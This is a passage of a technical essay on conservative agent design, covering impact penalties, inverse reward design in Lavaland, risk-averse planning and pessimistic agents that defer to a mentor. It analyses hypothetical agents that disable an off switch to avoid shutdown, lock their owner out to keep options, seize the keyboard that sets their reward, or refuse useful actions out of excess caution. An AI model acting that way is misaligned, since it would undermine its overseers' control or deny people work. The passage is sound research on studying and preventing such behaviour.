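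The model determines the weight λ, which is the odds of correction at each step. If the probability of correction is p = 1/9, the odds are 1/8, and multiplying by the loss of 4 gives 0.5, which equals what the robot gives up by staying in the hall. Turner (2022) identifies λ with these odds in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, but treats λ as growing without limit as p goes to zero. In fact λ also goes to zero, so an agent that expects correction only in the distant future should be less conservative.

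The experiments did not use these odds. The researchers set λ to 0.01 and multiplied the primary reward by 0.004, which gave the penalty a relative weight of 2.5. That weight would match a 71% chance of correction at every step, whereas an average wait of ten steps corresponds to odds of 1 to 9.

The no-op baseline does not change the best policy in the model, because the agent's choices cannot change s₀, so V̄(s₀) is a constant at each step. The baseline does matter in attainable utility preservation, where the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. A robot that enters a workshop receives the penalty only once, because doing nothing afterwards would leave it in the workshop anyway. The model instead subtracts the loss at every later step.

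Taking absolute values also matters. Entering the workshop the robot picks raises its optimal value from 14 to 15 under the reward function that favors that workshop, and lowers it from 14 to 5 under the other. The average loss is 4, but the average absolute change is 5. If the robot took absolute values in the model's formula, it would stay in the hall at any p above 1/11. If it also compared each action only with doing nothing at that step, as in attainable utility preservation, it would stay only at p above about 0.21. Neither threshold matches the 1/9 that maximizes expected reward.

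The 2019 paper justifies the absolute value with an argument from outside the model. If a robot will be switched off unless it acts, avoiding the shutdown increases its ability to pursue almost any goal. A penalty only on losses of this ability doesn't discourage the robot from hiding to avoid shutdown, but a penalty on every change discourages both hiding and shutting itself down. In a gridworld where the agent has two steps to disable an off switch, the full method left the switch alone, while the version that penalized only losses disabled it.

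In the 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues also tested a version of the penalty without the absolute value, which behaved exactly like the original. But the printed formula for this version penalizes gains in ability and rewards losses, the reverse of what the delayed game requires. The identical behavior suggests that tests in the two small environments cannot distinguish the candidate penalties. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived any existing method from the game, and that the choice of baseline and of what to count as a change "remains more of an art than a science".

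### Preparing for future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) justifies caution in a similar way. The agent knows its current task but may get another one later in the same environment. If it breaks a vase now, it can't put flowers in the vase later. The later task is to reach a goal state chosen uniformly at random, and reaching it gives a reward of 1, discounted by the number of steps. At each step, the agent gets an extra reward proportional to the average value of these possible tasks from its current state.

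The 2022 paper describes this as approximately a special case of Theorem 2.9, in which each candidate reward function rewards a single state. Krakovna and colleagues set the chance of a new task at each step to a fixed 1 − γ. They multiply the extra reward by a weight β, for which they tried values from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest that still let the agent complete its current task. The agent's caution therefore depends on how large β can be before the agent fails to complete that task, whereas in the delayed game it depends on how soon correction is likely.

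Rewarding an agent for future tasks can also lead it to interfere with other people. One of the test environments is a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a customer will eat a dish when it reaches the end of the belt. That would make any future task involving the dish impossible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues use a world with two states, A and B, to show how general the problem is. If the agent does nothing, A turns into B for good. With γ = 0.9, an agent that cares only about future tasks will keep the world in A unless B is at least ten times as likely to be the goal.

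Their remedy is to imagine a second agent that has done nothing since the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only up to the value that the idle agent could achieve. It therefore gains nothing by saving the sushi, which the idle agent would have lost anyway. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when the environment is deterministic. The table shows how many times per episode, on average, each agent interfered or caused a side effect.

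| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two coins and two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, compared with an idle agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward for being able to return to the start fails when the task is irreversible. The agent has to move the box or collect the coins, and it then loses the reward whether or not it does further damage, so it has no reason to avoid that damage. A neural-network version of the future-task reward was less reliable. In a larger puzzle with three coins and three boxes, an agent with this version caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

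The delayed game contains no idle agent. Taking the sushi would be the right choice if every state were equally likely to be what people wanted. It is wrong because the customer wants to eat, and a uniform distribution over goals does not reflect that. Comparing the agent with an idle one partly compensates for a poor distribution by assuming that whatever would have happened anyway is acceptable.

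The starting point of the comparison also matters. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. An agent that compares each action with doing nothing at that moment has no reason to close the door, because by then the vase will break if it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues' agent compares itself with one that never opened the door, so it closes the door. But if this agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, it may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is intact, instead of for the rescue.

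### Pausing before options disappear

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, want an agent that starts a plan with a large impact but stops just before a step that would destroy options. They therefore subtract the penalty when the agent compares actions, as in the version of the pie problem where the penalized agent makes the dough and stops. Their agent chooses the action that maximizes

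Q(s, a) − λ × E[max(Q_R(s, no-op) − Q_R(s, a), 0)],

where Q is the long-run value of the action for the current task and the average runs over the candidate reward functions R. Only losses count, so this agent lacks the protection against avoiding shutdown that the absolute value was meant to provide.

They test it on a problem in which two sources of information about a person's preferences disagree. For example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. In their simulated kitchen, the agent can turn flour into pasta or into dough, and dough into cake or toast. One source implies a reward of 3 for cake and 0 for toast, the other implies the reverse, and both imply 1 for pasta.

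If the agent adds the two reward functions together, it immediately makes cake or toast. This repeats the first check, since the sum ranks options exactly as the average does. If its candidate reward functions are all blends of the two sources, it makes dough and stops, because every blend favors cake or toast. If it also allows for each source being wrong about each dish separately, one candidate gives cake and toast 0 and pasta 1, so it leaves the flour unused. Uncertainty makes the agent pause, but when it pauses depends on which candidates it considers.

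A distribution that is too wide can stop the agent from doing anything useful. In another test, both sources favored cake. One way of combining them produced a normal distribution for the value of cake, with a mean of about 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. The agent therefore assigned a probability of about 22% to cake being bad and refused to bake one.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues assume that the agent will learn more about the reward, but the penalty doesn't depend on whether it will. In the hall, entering a workshop has a long-run value 0.45 higher than staying for another step, and the average loss in the penalty is 4.05, so the robot stays put whenever λ is above 1/9. This comparison doesn't change with time, so the robot stays forever, even if its owner has left for good. It then earns 5 in total, compared with 9.5 for entering a workshop at random. In the delayed game,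 the robot stops being cautious when there is nothing to learn, but here a designer who sets λ by hand also has to lower it by hand. Attainable utility preservation has the same limitation.

### Keeping options open can mean taking control

The 2022 paper warns that maximizing an agent's own POWER may be a bad idea. An agent that shares an environment with people might stop them from correcting it so that it can pursue its present objective. It might also travel too far away for them to reach it easily.

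Suppose the robot's owner plans to move into one of the two workshops and will choose it without regard to which is better for the robot. That would leave the robot with only one and lower the value of the hall from 14 to 9.5. If the robot can lock her out of both, it preserves 4.5 of expected optimal value. It will lock her out if its candidate reward functions only describe how useful it is in each room. If they also include her wish to use her own workshop, locking her out lowers V̄ and may not be worthwhile.

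An agent can therefore keep its options open and still harm people. If its candidate reward functions describe what people care about, keeping its options open is part of maximizing expected reward, and harming people lowers that reward. Random auxiliary rewards and uniformly chosen goal states give no special weight to anyone's interests, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue them may take the customer's sushi.

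The game also avoids the issue by assuming that correction arrives whatever the agent does. Suppose the robot can climb to a gallery where the reward is still 0.5 per step but there are more workshops to choose from, which raises V̄ to 18. If it assumes that p is 0.2 everywhere, it values waiting in the gallery at 13.4 and waiting in the hall at 10.8, so it climbs. But if it can't hear its owner from the gallery, it waits forever and earns 5. A robot that knew this would stay in the hall, because the extra options are useless if it never learns the true reward function. As in the off-switch game, an agent that wants to learn the true reward function has a reason to stay within its owner's reach while it still has something to learn.

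An agent that is certain of its objective has no such reason. Turner proves in his thesis that in a range of reasonable situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that avoids deactivation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes shutdown and redirection as states from which an agent can attain fewer goals, but notes that Turner's theorems are about distributions of goals. The theorems support the claim that incentives to avoid these states are typical, but do not prove that any particular agent has them.

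POWER is also an imperfect measure of control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) objects that it depends on the chosen distribution over rewards and does not distinguish control from luck. For example, a sealed workshop that was certain to give a reward of 2 per step would have a POWER of 2, more than the hall's 1.5, even though a robot inside it would have no choices. An agent that maximizes expected reward should still prefer the sealed workshop, but the objection matters to anyone who wants to use POWER to detect an agent that is gaining too much control.

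Some researchers have tried to build acceptance of correction into the objective. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks keeping the off switch working and avoiding irreversible effects above the agent's task, so no amount of task reward can outweigh them. It also proves that neither accepting correction nor benefiting people guarantees the other. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a procedure for modifying a goal so that the agent accepts updates to it.

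Another approach is to have the agent preserve people's options instead of its own. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, without trying to learn which goals they actually have. In the hall, such an agent would have reason to leave the workshops unlocked. A follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), advises against fully maximizing the measure, because any such measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, and an agent that maximized it could drive those aspects to undesirable states. The proposed agent instead chooses actions at random, with higher probabilities for those that leave people with more measured power.

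## Inverse reward design: avoiding lava by planning for the worst case

The robot in the hall kept its choices open because clearer instructions were coming. Inverse reward design, a method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, is for a robot that must rely on the instructions it already has. In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She considers only these two terrains, and her test map contains no others, so her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value. If the robot is then used where there is lava and treats that function as the definition of what she wants, it may drive into the lava.

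The method infers what Alice meant and then plans for the worst case. The inference makes the robot unsure about lava, but the robot avoids lava because of the worst-case planning.

### The written reward function as evidence

Inverse reward design treats the reward function Alice wrote as evidence about the true one, but as good evidence only for the map she had in mind when she wrote it.

Each path through a map has feature counts φ, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. The true reward of a path is w · φ, which multiplies each count by its true weight and adds up the results. Let w̃ be the weights that Alice wrote, and let φ̃ be the average feature counts of a robot that follows them on the training map. The model assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behavior that she really likes on that map:

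P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × w · φ̃).

Here β measures how good she is at designing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's posterior over the true weights:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ̃) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward function that Alice could have written.

Suppose Alice can choose between only two reward functions, one that keeps the robot off the grass and one that sends it across two grass cells. The robot initially thinks the true weight on grass is equally likely to be −1 or +1, and β is 1. Alice chooses the first. She would do so with probability 0.88 if the true weight were −1 and with probability 0.12 if it were +1, so the robot is now 88% sure that she dislikes driving on grass.

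The agent has learned nothing about lava. The training map has none, so the lava count is 0 whichever reward function Alice writes, and the weight on lava drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). The posterior for that weight is therefore the same as the prior, even if Alice's code contains a number for lava, because any other number would have produced the same behavior on her map.

Computing Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every reward function that Alice could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of those reward functions. The other replaces Z(w) with a sum over all possible paths. The second approximation amounts to running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if Alice had demonstrated the behavior β times.

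### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a gridworld with dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In two simple versions, the robot had indicators for each type of terrain. One version added lava to the test map. In the other, two sensors reported the terrain and always agreed in training, but at test time one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as a target.

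Two harder versions had no indicator for lava. The robot saw 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted a reward of 1 for targets, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. She either fitted a linear function to 1,000 samples of the familiar terrains or trained a classifier to recognize them and assigned the rewards to its outputs.

Robots that combined the inference with worst-case planning reliably avoided lava in the simple versions and did about as well with the linear function. Robots that took the written reward function literally often drove into the lava. All the methods did much worse with the classifier, which was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target.

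The experiment did not include a robot that made the inference and then maximized expected reward. The results therefore show that combining the inference with worst-case planning works, but not which part kept the robots off the lava.

### The same beliefs with two planners

Suppose two robots have made the same inference and are equally unsure about lava. Each has the same three weights for lava drawn from the posterior, −5, 0 and +5, and cutting across one lava cell saves 2 units of effort. The mean weight is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward values the cut at +2 and takes it. The worst weight is −5, so a robot that plans for the worst case values the cut at −3 and goes round.

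In training, the robot's behavior depends only on the combined weight on its two sensors, so the posterior does not determine which one Alice cares about. If the two are equally likely, a lava cell that looks like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other is worth either 1 or −0.2. Its mean reward of 0.4 makes it more attractive than dirt, which is worth 0.1, but its worst case is −0.2. A real target is worth 1 whichever sensor matters.

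Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose a worst-case planner because, as they explain in their appendix, a robot that planned with the mean reward would ignore its uncertainty. By the two checks in the first section, the robot's caution comes from risk aversion. The caution disappears if the robot becomes certain that lava has a weight of 0, and it remains if the robot can never learn more about lava.

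Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran the comparison missing from the Lavaland experiments. Their robot knows the reward of every tile in a small grid except one. Its prior for that tile's reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. It then watches one expert demonstration, which does not settle whether the tile is worth crossing. From the cell below the unknown tile, the robot can go up through it to the goal or take a longer route around it.

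When the robot planned on the posterior mean, it valued going up at 8.0 and going round at 5.2, so it crossed the tile. When it planned on the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of going up fell to 2.7 and it went round. The value of the longer route should barely change, because its rewards are almost certain. If the penalty is proportional to the number of standard deviations subtracted, the robot switches routes at slightly more than one.

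Caution attributed to risk aversion can have another cause. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) taught a simulated ground vehicle to drive through a village. The demonstrations were almost entirely on asphalt and included no mud. A standard learning method left the weight on mud at 0, above the −0.30 it gave grass, and the vehicle spent 31%, 17% and 90% of its time in mud in three tests. Their method gives a terrain the lowest possible weight, here −2, if the vehicle is almost completely unsure about it, and otherwise uses the mean. Vehicles trained this way avoided mud altogether in two of the three tests, although in one of those their route was more than 60% longer.

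But the two versions of the method gave mud weights of −0.69 and −1.25, not the minimum of −2. Their uncertainty about mud was 0.98 and 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the 0.99 threshold for using the lowest weight, so both acted on the mean. The maximum possible weight was 1, and the demonstrations had shown that asphalt had that weight, so an unfamiliar terrain could not be better than asphalt and was worse on average. The vehicles avoided mud because of this prior, and a risk-neutral vehicle with the same beliefs would have done the same.

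### The worst case for a path and for a step

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered two forms of worst-case planning. A path-wide planner adds up the reward of a whole path under each sampled reward function and takes the lowest total. A per-step planner takes the lowest reward in each cell and then adds up these minimums. The per-step planner is more conservative because a different reward function can supply the worst case at each step. In a preliminary comparison, it was also substantially more robust.

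They suspect the cause was the small sample of reward functions. Suppose there are four unfamiliar terrains, and the posterior independently gives each one a weight of −5, 0 or +5 with equal probability. In a sample of ten reward functions, there is a 93% chance that every terrain gets −5 from at least one of them, but only a 12% chance that at least one of them gives −5 to all four terrains. A path-wide planner will therefore usually underestimate how bad crossing all four could be.

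On this explanation, the per-step planner did better because it makes up for poor sampling, and with a better sample it can be too cautious. Suppose one of two rooms contains something worth 3, the other is empty, and the robot doesn't know which is which. Visiting both uses effort worth 1 and yields 3 under every candidate reward function, so the path-wide planner visits both. The per-step planner values each room at its worst case of 0, so it stays where it is and gives up a certain gain of 2.

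The per-step planner also behaves exactly like a robot that is certain of a single reward function, the one that gives each cell its lowest reward under any candidate. As with the mean-reward agent, the posterior affects its choices only through that function, but here the function is pessimistic.

The robot becomes more pessimistic as the number of samples increases. If the posterior for the weight on lava is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, the lowest of 10 samples is about −7.7 on average, and the lowest of 100 is about −12.5. A designer who draws more samples to improve accuracy also makes the robot more cautious.

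### Choosing a zero

A worst-case planner's choices, unlike a risk-neutral agent's, depend on where each candidate reward function has its zero. In inverse reward design, a designer can move the zeros by adding the same constant vector to every option's features, which shifts the rewards by a different amount under each candidate.

For example, suppose two candidate reward functions are equally likely. Path A is worth 6 and path B is worth 2 under the first, while A is worth 3 and B is worth 4 under the second. The mean reward of A is 1.5 higher than that of B, and this difference stays the same wherever we set the zero of each reward function.

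| Zero point | Worst case for A | Worst case for B | Choice of the worst-case planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 3 | 2 | A |
| Path A | 0 | −4 | A |
| Path B | −1 | 0 | B |

When B is the zero, the planner will choose A only if A is at least as good as B under every candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this kind of dependence on the zero clearly undesirable, because the zero of a feature is usually arbitrary. They prove that adding a constant to all the features in training leaves the posterior unchanged, so the robot can't infer where the zero should be from Alice's reward function. The designer has to choose a reference point, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three.

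One option is to set the initial state's features to zero, so that staying there is worth 0 under every candidate reward function. The robot then moves only if an alternative is worth more than 0 even in its worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this desirable because the robot tries to stay in place when it is very unsure about the rewards.

But the robot stays because the designer set the starting cell's value to 0, even if it has no evidence that staying is safe. Suppose it starts on a lava cell, with the same three possible weights of −5, 0 and +5, next to a dirt cell worth 0. Relative to the starting cell, staying is worth 0 for certain, while moving to the dirt is worth +5, 0 or −5. The worst case of moving is −5, so the robot stays on the lava.

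The average feature counts from the training map are another possible reference point. The robot tries to behave as it would have on that map. If it starts on lava, it moves to the dirt, because the dirt is familiar and worth close to 0 under every candidate, while the lava could be worth −5. This reference point worked best in the preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the training and test maps were similar, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of path. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

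The third reference point is the logarithm of the sum of exp(w · φ) over all possible paths. If one path is clearly the best under a candidate, this number is close to that path's reward, so the robot in effect measures how far each path falls short of the best one. In the example above, the worst case is −1.3 for A and −4.0 for B, so the planner chooses A.

A demonstrator can also serve as the reference point. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), Brown and colleagues let a risk-averse agent compare its return with the demonstrator's under the same reward function. The agent imitates the demonstrator where the reward is uncertain and tries to do better where it is confident that a state is good or bad. If the demonstrator walked across an unfamiliar tile, copying that step carries no risk by this measure, so the same risk aversion that keeps another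 robot off the tile can lead this one across it.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use a reference policy both to set the zero point of reward and to define the set of candidate reward functions. They assume that the true reward function has a known correlation r with the written one over the situations the reference policy visits. Their agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across all reward functions that fit this assumption.

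Suppose the reference policy spends equal time in four places, which the written reward function scores at +1, +1, −1 and −1, and suppose r is 0.8. If rewards are scaled so that the reference policy has a value of 0 and rewards have a standard deviation of 1, spending all the time in one of the +1 places has a worst-case value of −0.05. Splitting the time equally between the two +1 places has a worst-case value of 0.8, because if the true reward is unusually low in one, the assumed correlation requires it to be higher in the other. The agent therefore has a reason not to concentrate on a single place that the written reward function may have overrated.

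The assumption places no limit on rewards in places the reference policy never visits, so the worst case there is arbitrarily bad. If the reference policy never crosses lava, the agent won't cross it for any finite gain. Liu and colleagues tested their method in five environments and report better worst-case returns than with an earlier method, which relies on one written reward function and penalizes departures from the reference policy.

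### Avoiding good surprises

A robot that avoids lava because lava is unfamiliar will also avoid other unfamiliar things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. If an unfamiliar object is worth 1,000 with probability 0.99 and −1 with probability 0.01, its expected value is about 990, but a worst-case planner values it at −1 and leaves it alone. They expect that using the posterior to ask the designer further questions will be key.

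Another problem with subtracting the variance is that it penalizes good surprises as well as bad ones. Suppose one option is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and the alternative is certain to be worth 0. The uncertain option can't turn out worse, but its variance is 0.25, so an agent that subtracts 100 times the variance values it at 0.5 − 25 = −24.5 and refuses it. The agent would even prefer an option certain to be worth −3.

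*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) tested how caution affects a robot's performance in a 12-by-12 gridworld, where a simulated person answered the robot's questions about the reward function. Two planners subtracted the variance, either once or 100 times, and two took the worst case per cell, over either 10 or 100 samples. Subtracting the variance once gave the best combination of reward and certainty. The more cautious planner in each pair kept the robot close to its starting point on an example map. Liampas calls such robots blind to success, because they ignore their goal and stay where they are confident of the reward.

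While the robot was unsure of the reward function, even the best of these planners earned much less than one that maximized expected reward. The gap closed abruptly once the answers had almost determined the reward function, at about the same time as the planner without risk aversion became optimal. In this setting, caution therefore reduces reward most when the robot is most uncertain, which is also when it is most likely to make a mistake.

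To measure the trade-off, Bajgar and colleagues compared policies on 100 random gridworlds. Some policies maximized the average return over the posterior, and others maximized the average return over its worst tenth. They ran the comparison with a slow sampling method, as a stand-in for the true posterior, and with their own faster approximation. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward function scores 100. Averages over the posterior can exceed 100 because some of its reward functions offer more reward than the true one.

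| Posterior and planner | True reward function | Average over the posterior | Average over its worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sampling, average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Slow sampling, worst tenth | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Approximation, average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| Approximation, worst tenth | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |

With slow sampling, planning for the worst tenth lost 4.4 points on average and gained 2.2 points in the bad cases. With the approximation, it lost 16.8 points on average and gained only 0.7 in the bad cases, a gain well within the margin of error. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that their approximation is less accurate in the tail of the distribution than at its mean. Risk-averse planning relies on the tail, so with a rough posterior it loses points on average without improving the bad cases.

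### Is it right to penalize spread in reward?

Any penalty on the spread of rewards gives up some expected reward. This seems like a mistake if the reward function measures what the person cares about, because the reward function can already include their attitude to risk.

Suppose Alice's reward from x coins is √x, so each extra coin matters less to her. An even chance of 0 or 100 coins has an expected reward of 5, the same as 25 coins for certain. A robot that maximizes her expected reward will therefore turn down the gamble if it can get her 30 coins for certain. If the robot also subtracts 0.2 standard deviations of reward, it values the gamble at 4 and will take even 20 certain coins instead. Alice would prefer the gamble to 20 coins, so the penalty makes her worse off by her own standards.

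*Risk-Averse AIs*, a report from the research organization Forethought, argues that companies should train AI systems to be risk-averse in resources, in the way √x represents, so that a system with bad goals would prefer a modest offer to a risky attempt at takeover. Such a system still maximizes expected utility, as a co-author notes in a comment on Forethought's newsletter, whereas an agent that penalizes spread in reward itself does not.

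The losses from caution can add up. Suppose a robot meets 1,000 strange tiles like the shortcut in the first section, each worth +0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 4.5. If the tiles are independent, crossing them all gives about 500, with a standard deviation of about 142, so the robot is almost certain to do better than one that refuses every tile and gets 0. But uncertainty about reward often does not average out. If all the tiles are of the same unknown kind, and crossing does not reveal what they are, the robot gains 2,000 with probability 0.9 and loses 13,000 with probability 0.1. The expected gain is still 500, so the objection to the penalty still applies, but crossing many tiles no longer makes a gain almost certain.

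The main reply is that a penalty provides a safety margin if the robot's posterior is wrong. Suppose the robot believes a tile has a 0.1 chance of being harmful, but the correct probability is 0.2. Crossing then has an expected reward of −1, and a robot that subtracts 0.2 standard deviations avoids this loss by going round. If the posterior is correct, going round loses 0.5. The margin is therefore worth having if the chance of an error of this size is more than one in three.

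A designer who can estimate that chance doesn't need the penalty, because she can include the chance in the robot's beliefs. If there is a one in three chance that the probability of harm is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the overall probability is 2/15, which is exactly where a risk-neutral robot stops crossing. The case for a separate penalty therefore depends on errors that the designer suspects but cannot express as probabilities. She has good reason to suspect some, because Alice chose her numbers to make the robot take a sensible route on one map, not to show whether she would accept a 10% chance of losing the robot.

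A penalty on spread protects only against errors that make the candidate reward functions disagree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method is unlikely to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward function, and they mention terrain encoded by its color as a case where it might not. Suppose the robot sees only how red each cell is, with 0 for grass, 0.5 for dirt and 1 for lava, and considers only reward functions that are linear in redness. If the training map establishes that grass is worth −0.2 and dirt 0.1, every remaining candidate gives lava a value of 0.4. There is no spread to penalize, and a worst-case planner prefers lava to dirt.

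## Pessimistic agents that hand over to a mentor

The lava robot planned for the worst case but had nobody to ask. To build an agent that avoids disasters its designers never thought to describe, Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give a worst-case planner a mentor, a person or trusted program that can choose an action on its behalf. They prove that their agent avoids such disasters with high probability if the true model of its environment is among those it considers.

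### How the agent chooses

This agent is uncertain about its whole environment, including the reward. It considers many world-models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far, and many mentor-models, which predict how the mentor would act. It updates the probabilities of both by Bayes' rule. The agent sees its rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. The value of a plan under a world-model is the plan's expected discounted reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

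A parameter β, also between 0 and 1, sets the degree of pessimism. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the world-models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds β.
2. It values each plan by its lowest value under any model it has kept, and finds the plan for which this worst case is highest. Call that value Y.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their posterior probabilities, and computes the value X of acting like that mentor in that world.
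4. It draws a positive random number Z. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise, the agent takes the first action of its own plan.

Suppose going around a strange tile is worth 0.5 under every world-model. Crossing it is worth 0.6 if the tile is ordinary (probability 0.9), 0.3 if it is delicate (probability 0.07), and 0 if crossing permanently ends all reward (probability 0.03).

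| β | Models the robot keeps | Worst-case value of crossing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Ordinary | 0.6 | Crosses |
| 0.95 | Ordinary, delicate | 0.3 | Goes round |
| 0.98 | All three | 0 | Goes round |

A robot that averaged over the models would value crossing at 0.56 and cross. But a low β can make the robot bolder than averaging would. If the tile were ordinary with probability 0.6 and crossing ended all reward with probability 0.4, the average value of crossing would be 0.36. A robot with β = 0.5 would keep only the ordinary model and cross anyway.

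At β = 0.95, the robot goes round but occasionally calls the mentor. Suppose it thinks the mentor is equally likely to cross or go round. With probability 0.45, it draws the ordinary tile together with a mentor who crosses, so X is 0.6 and Y is 0.5. If Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, it is below X − Y = 0.1 with probability 0.05, so the robot calls the mentor on about 2% of its visits. If the mentor crosses and the reward matches the ordinary tile, the other two models are ruled out and the robot crosses by itself from then on. If the mentor goes round, the robot expects less from the mentor and calls less often.

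### What Cohen and Hutter prove

They assume that the true world-model μ and the mentor's actual policy are among the candidates and have positive probability. They also assume that every reward the agent receives is at least some small positive number, so the agent can expect a reward of 0 but never receives one.

In the limit, the agent's own policy does at least as well as the mentor's. With probability 1,

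lim inf [V(agent) − V(mentor)] ≥ 0,

where both values are under μ and start from whatever situation the agent has reached. The probability of calling the mentor also goes to 0.

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be any event that a program can detect from the agent's history, within limits on time and memory that also define the set of world-models. The designers don't have to know what E is. Let μ_E be a world-model that matches μ until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever, and let w(μ_E) be its prior probability. Then

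Pr(the agent never makes E happen for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E).

The proof depends on keeping μ_E among the models in step 1. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make identical predictions, so evidence can't change the ratio of their probabilities. The agent must keep μ_E whenever its probability exceeds 1 − β, because the models it drops have a total probability below 1 − β. While it keeps μ_E, any plan that starts by causing E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses another plan, or calls the mentor if every plan is worth 0. The term (1 − β)/w(μ_E) bounds the chance that the probability of μ_E ever falls to 1 − β or below.

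If w(μ_E) is 0.01 and β is 0.9999, the chance that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most 1%. At β = 0.95, the theorem guarantees nothing unless w(μ_E) exceeds 0.05, and at most 19 world-models can exceed that at once. The designer has to choose β without knowing how much probability the agent gives to the models that matter.

This caution doesn't fade with experience, whereas the robot in the off-switch game asks the human less as it learns. The caution ends if the mentor causes E and the rewards continue, because that refutes μ_E. The agent may then cause E itself.

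The agent's behavior can differ from the mentor's. Suppose the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 and tails 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever β is. With probability 1, an outside observer eventually becomes 99% sure that the choices favor heads, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice.

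The safety theorem still applies, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent almost never makes the choice that completes E. The mentor must therefore complete it, with an ordinary toss, after the agent has brought the sequence to that point. The guarantee covers only the last step. In the same way, an agent could drive to the edge of a cliff and then hand the wheel to a mentor who would never have driven there.

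### Averaging instead of the worst case

Suppose μ_E has a probability of 0.01, and the other models agree that causing E is worth 0.6 while the best familiar plan is worth 0.5. An agent that averages over the models values causing E at 0.594, so it causes E. It would avoid causing E only if the probability of μ_E were above 1/6. The safety theorem therefore fails for this agent, and so does its corollary that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take.

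The other two guarantees don't need pessimism. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes an agent called Mentee that explores only by deferring to a mentor. It also reaches the mentor's level of reward while deferring less and less, but the paper's safety guarantee covers only its exploration.

Averaging also gives the agent a reason to experiment. Cohen and Hutter imagine an agent whose operators type in its rewards. In one world-model, the reward is whatever number someone types, and in another it is the operators' satisfaction. Suppose the two are equally likely and honest work is worth 0.7 under both. Seizing the keyboard permanently is worth 1 under the first and 0.1 under the second, for an average of 0.55. But the agent could seize it and give it back if the reward fell. If seizing and returning it is worth 0.65, this plan averages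 0.825, so an agent that maximizes the average will try it. A worst-case planner values the plan at 0.65 and keeps working honestly.

Here the prospect of learning makes the averaging agent more dangerous, as it did with the robot that could learn about a tile only by crossing it. Cohen and Hutter's argument, which they present as informal, works only if the model based on satisfaction is probable enough for the agent to keep.

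### Removing the mentor

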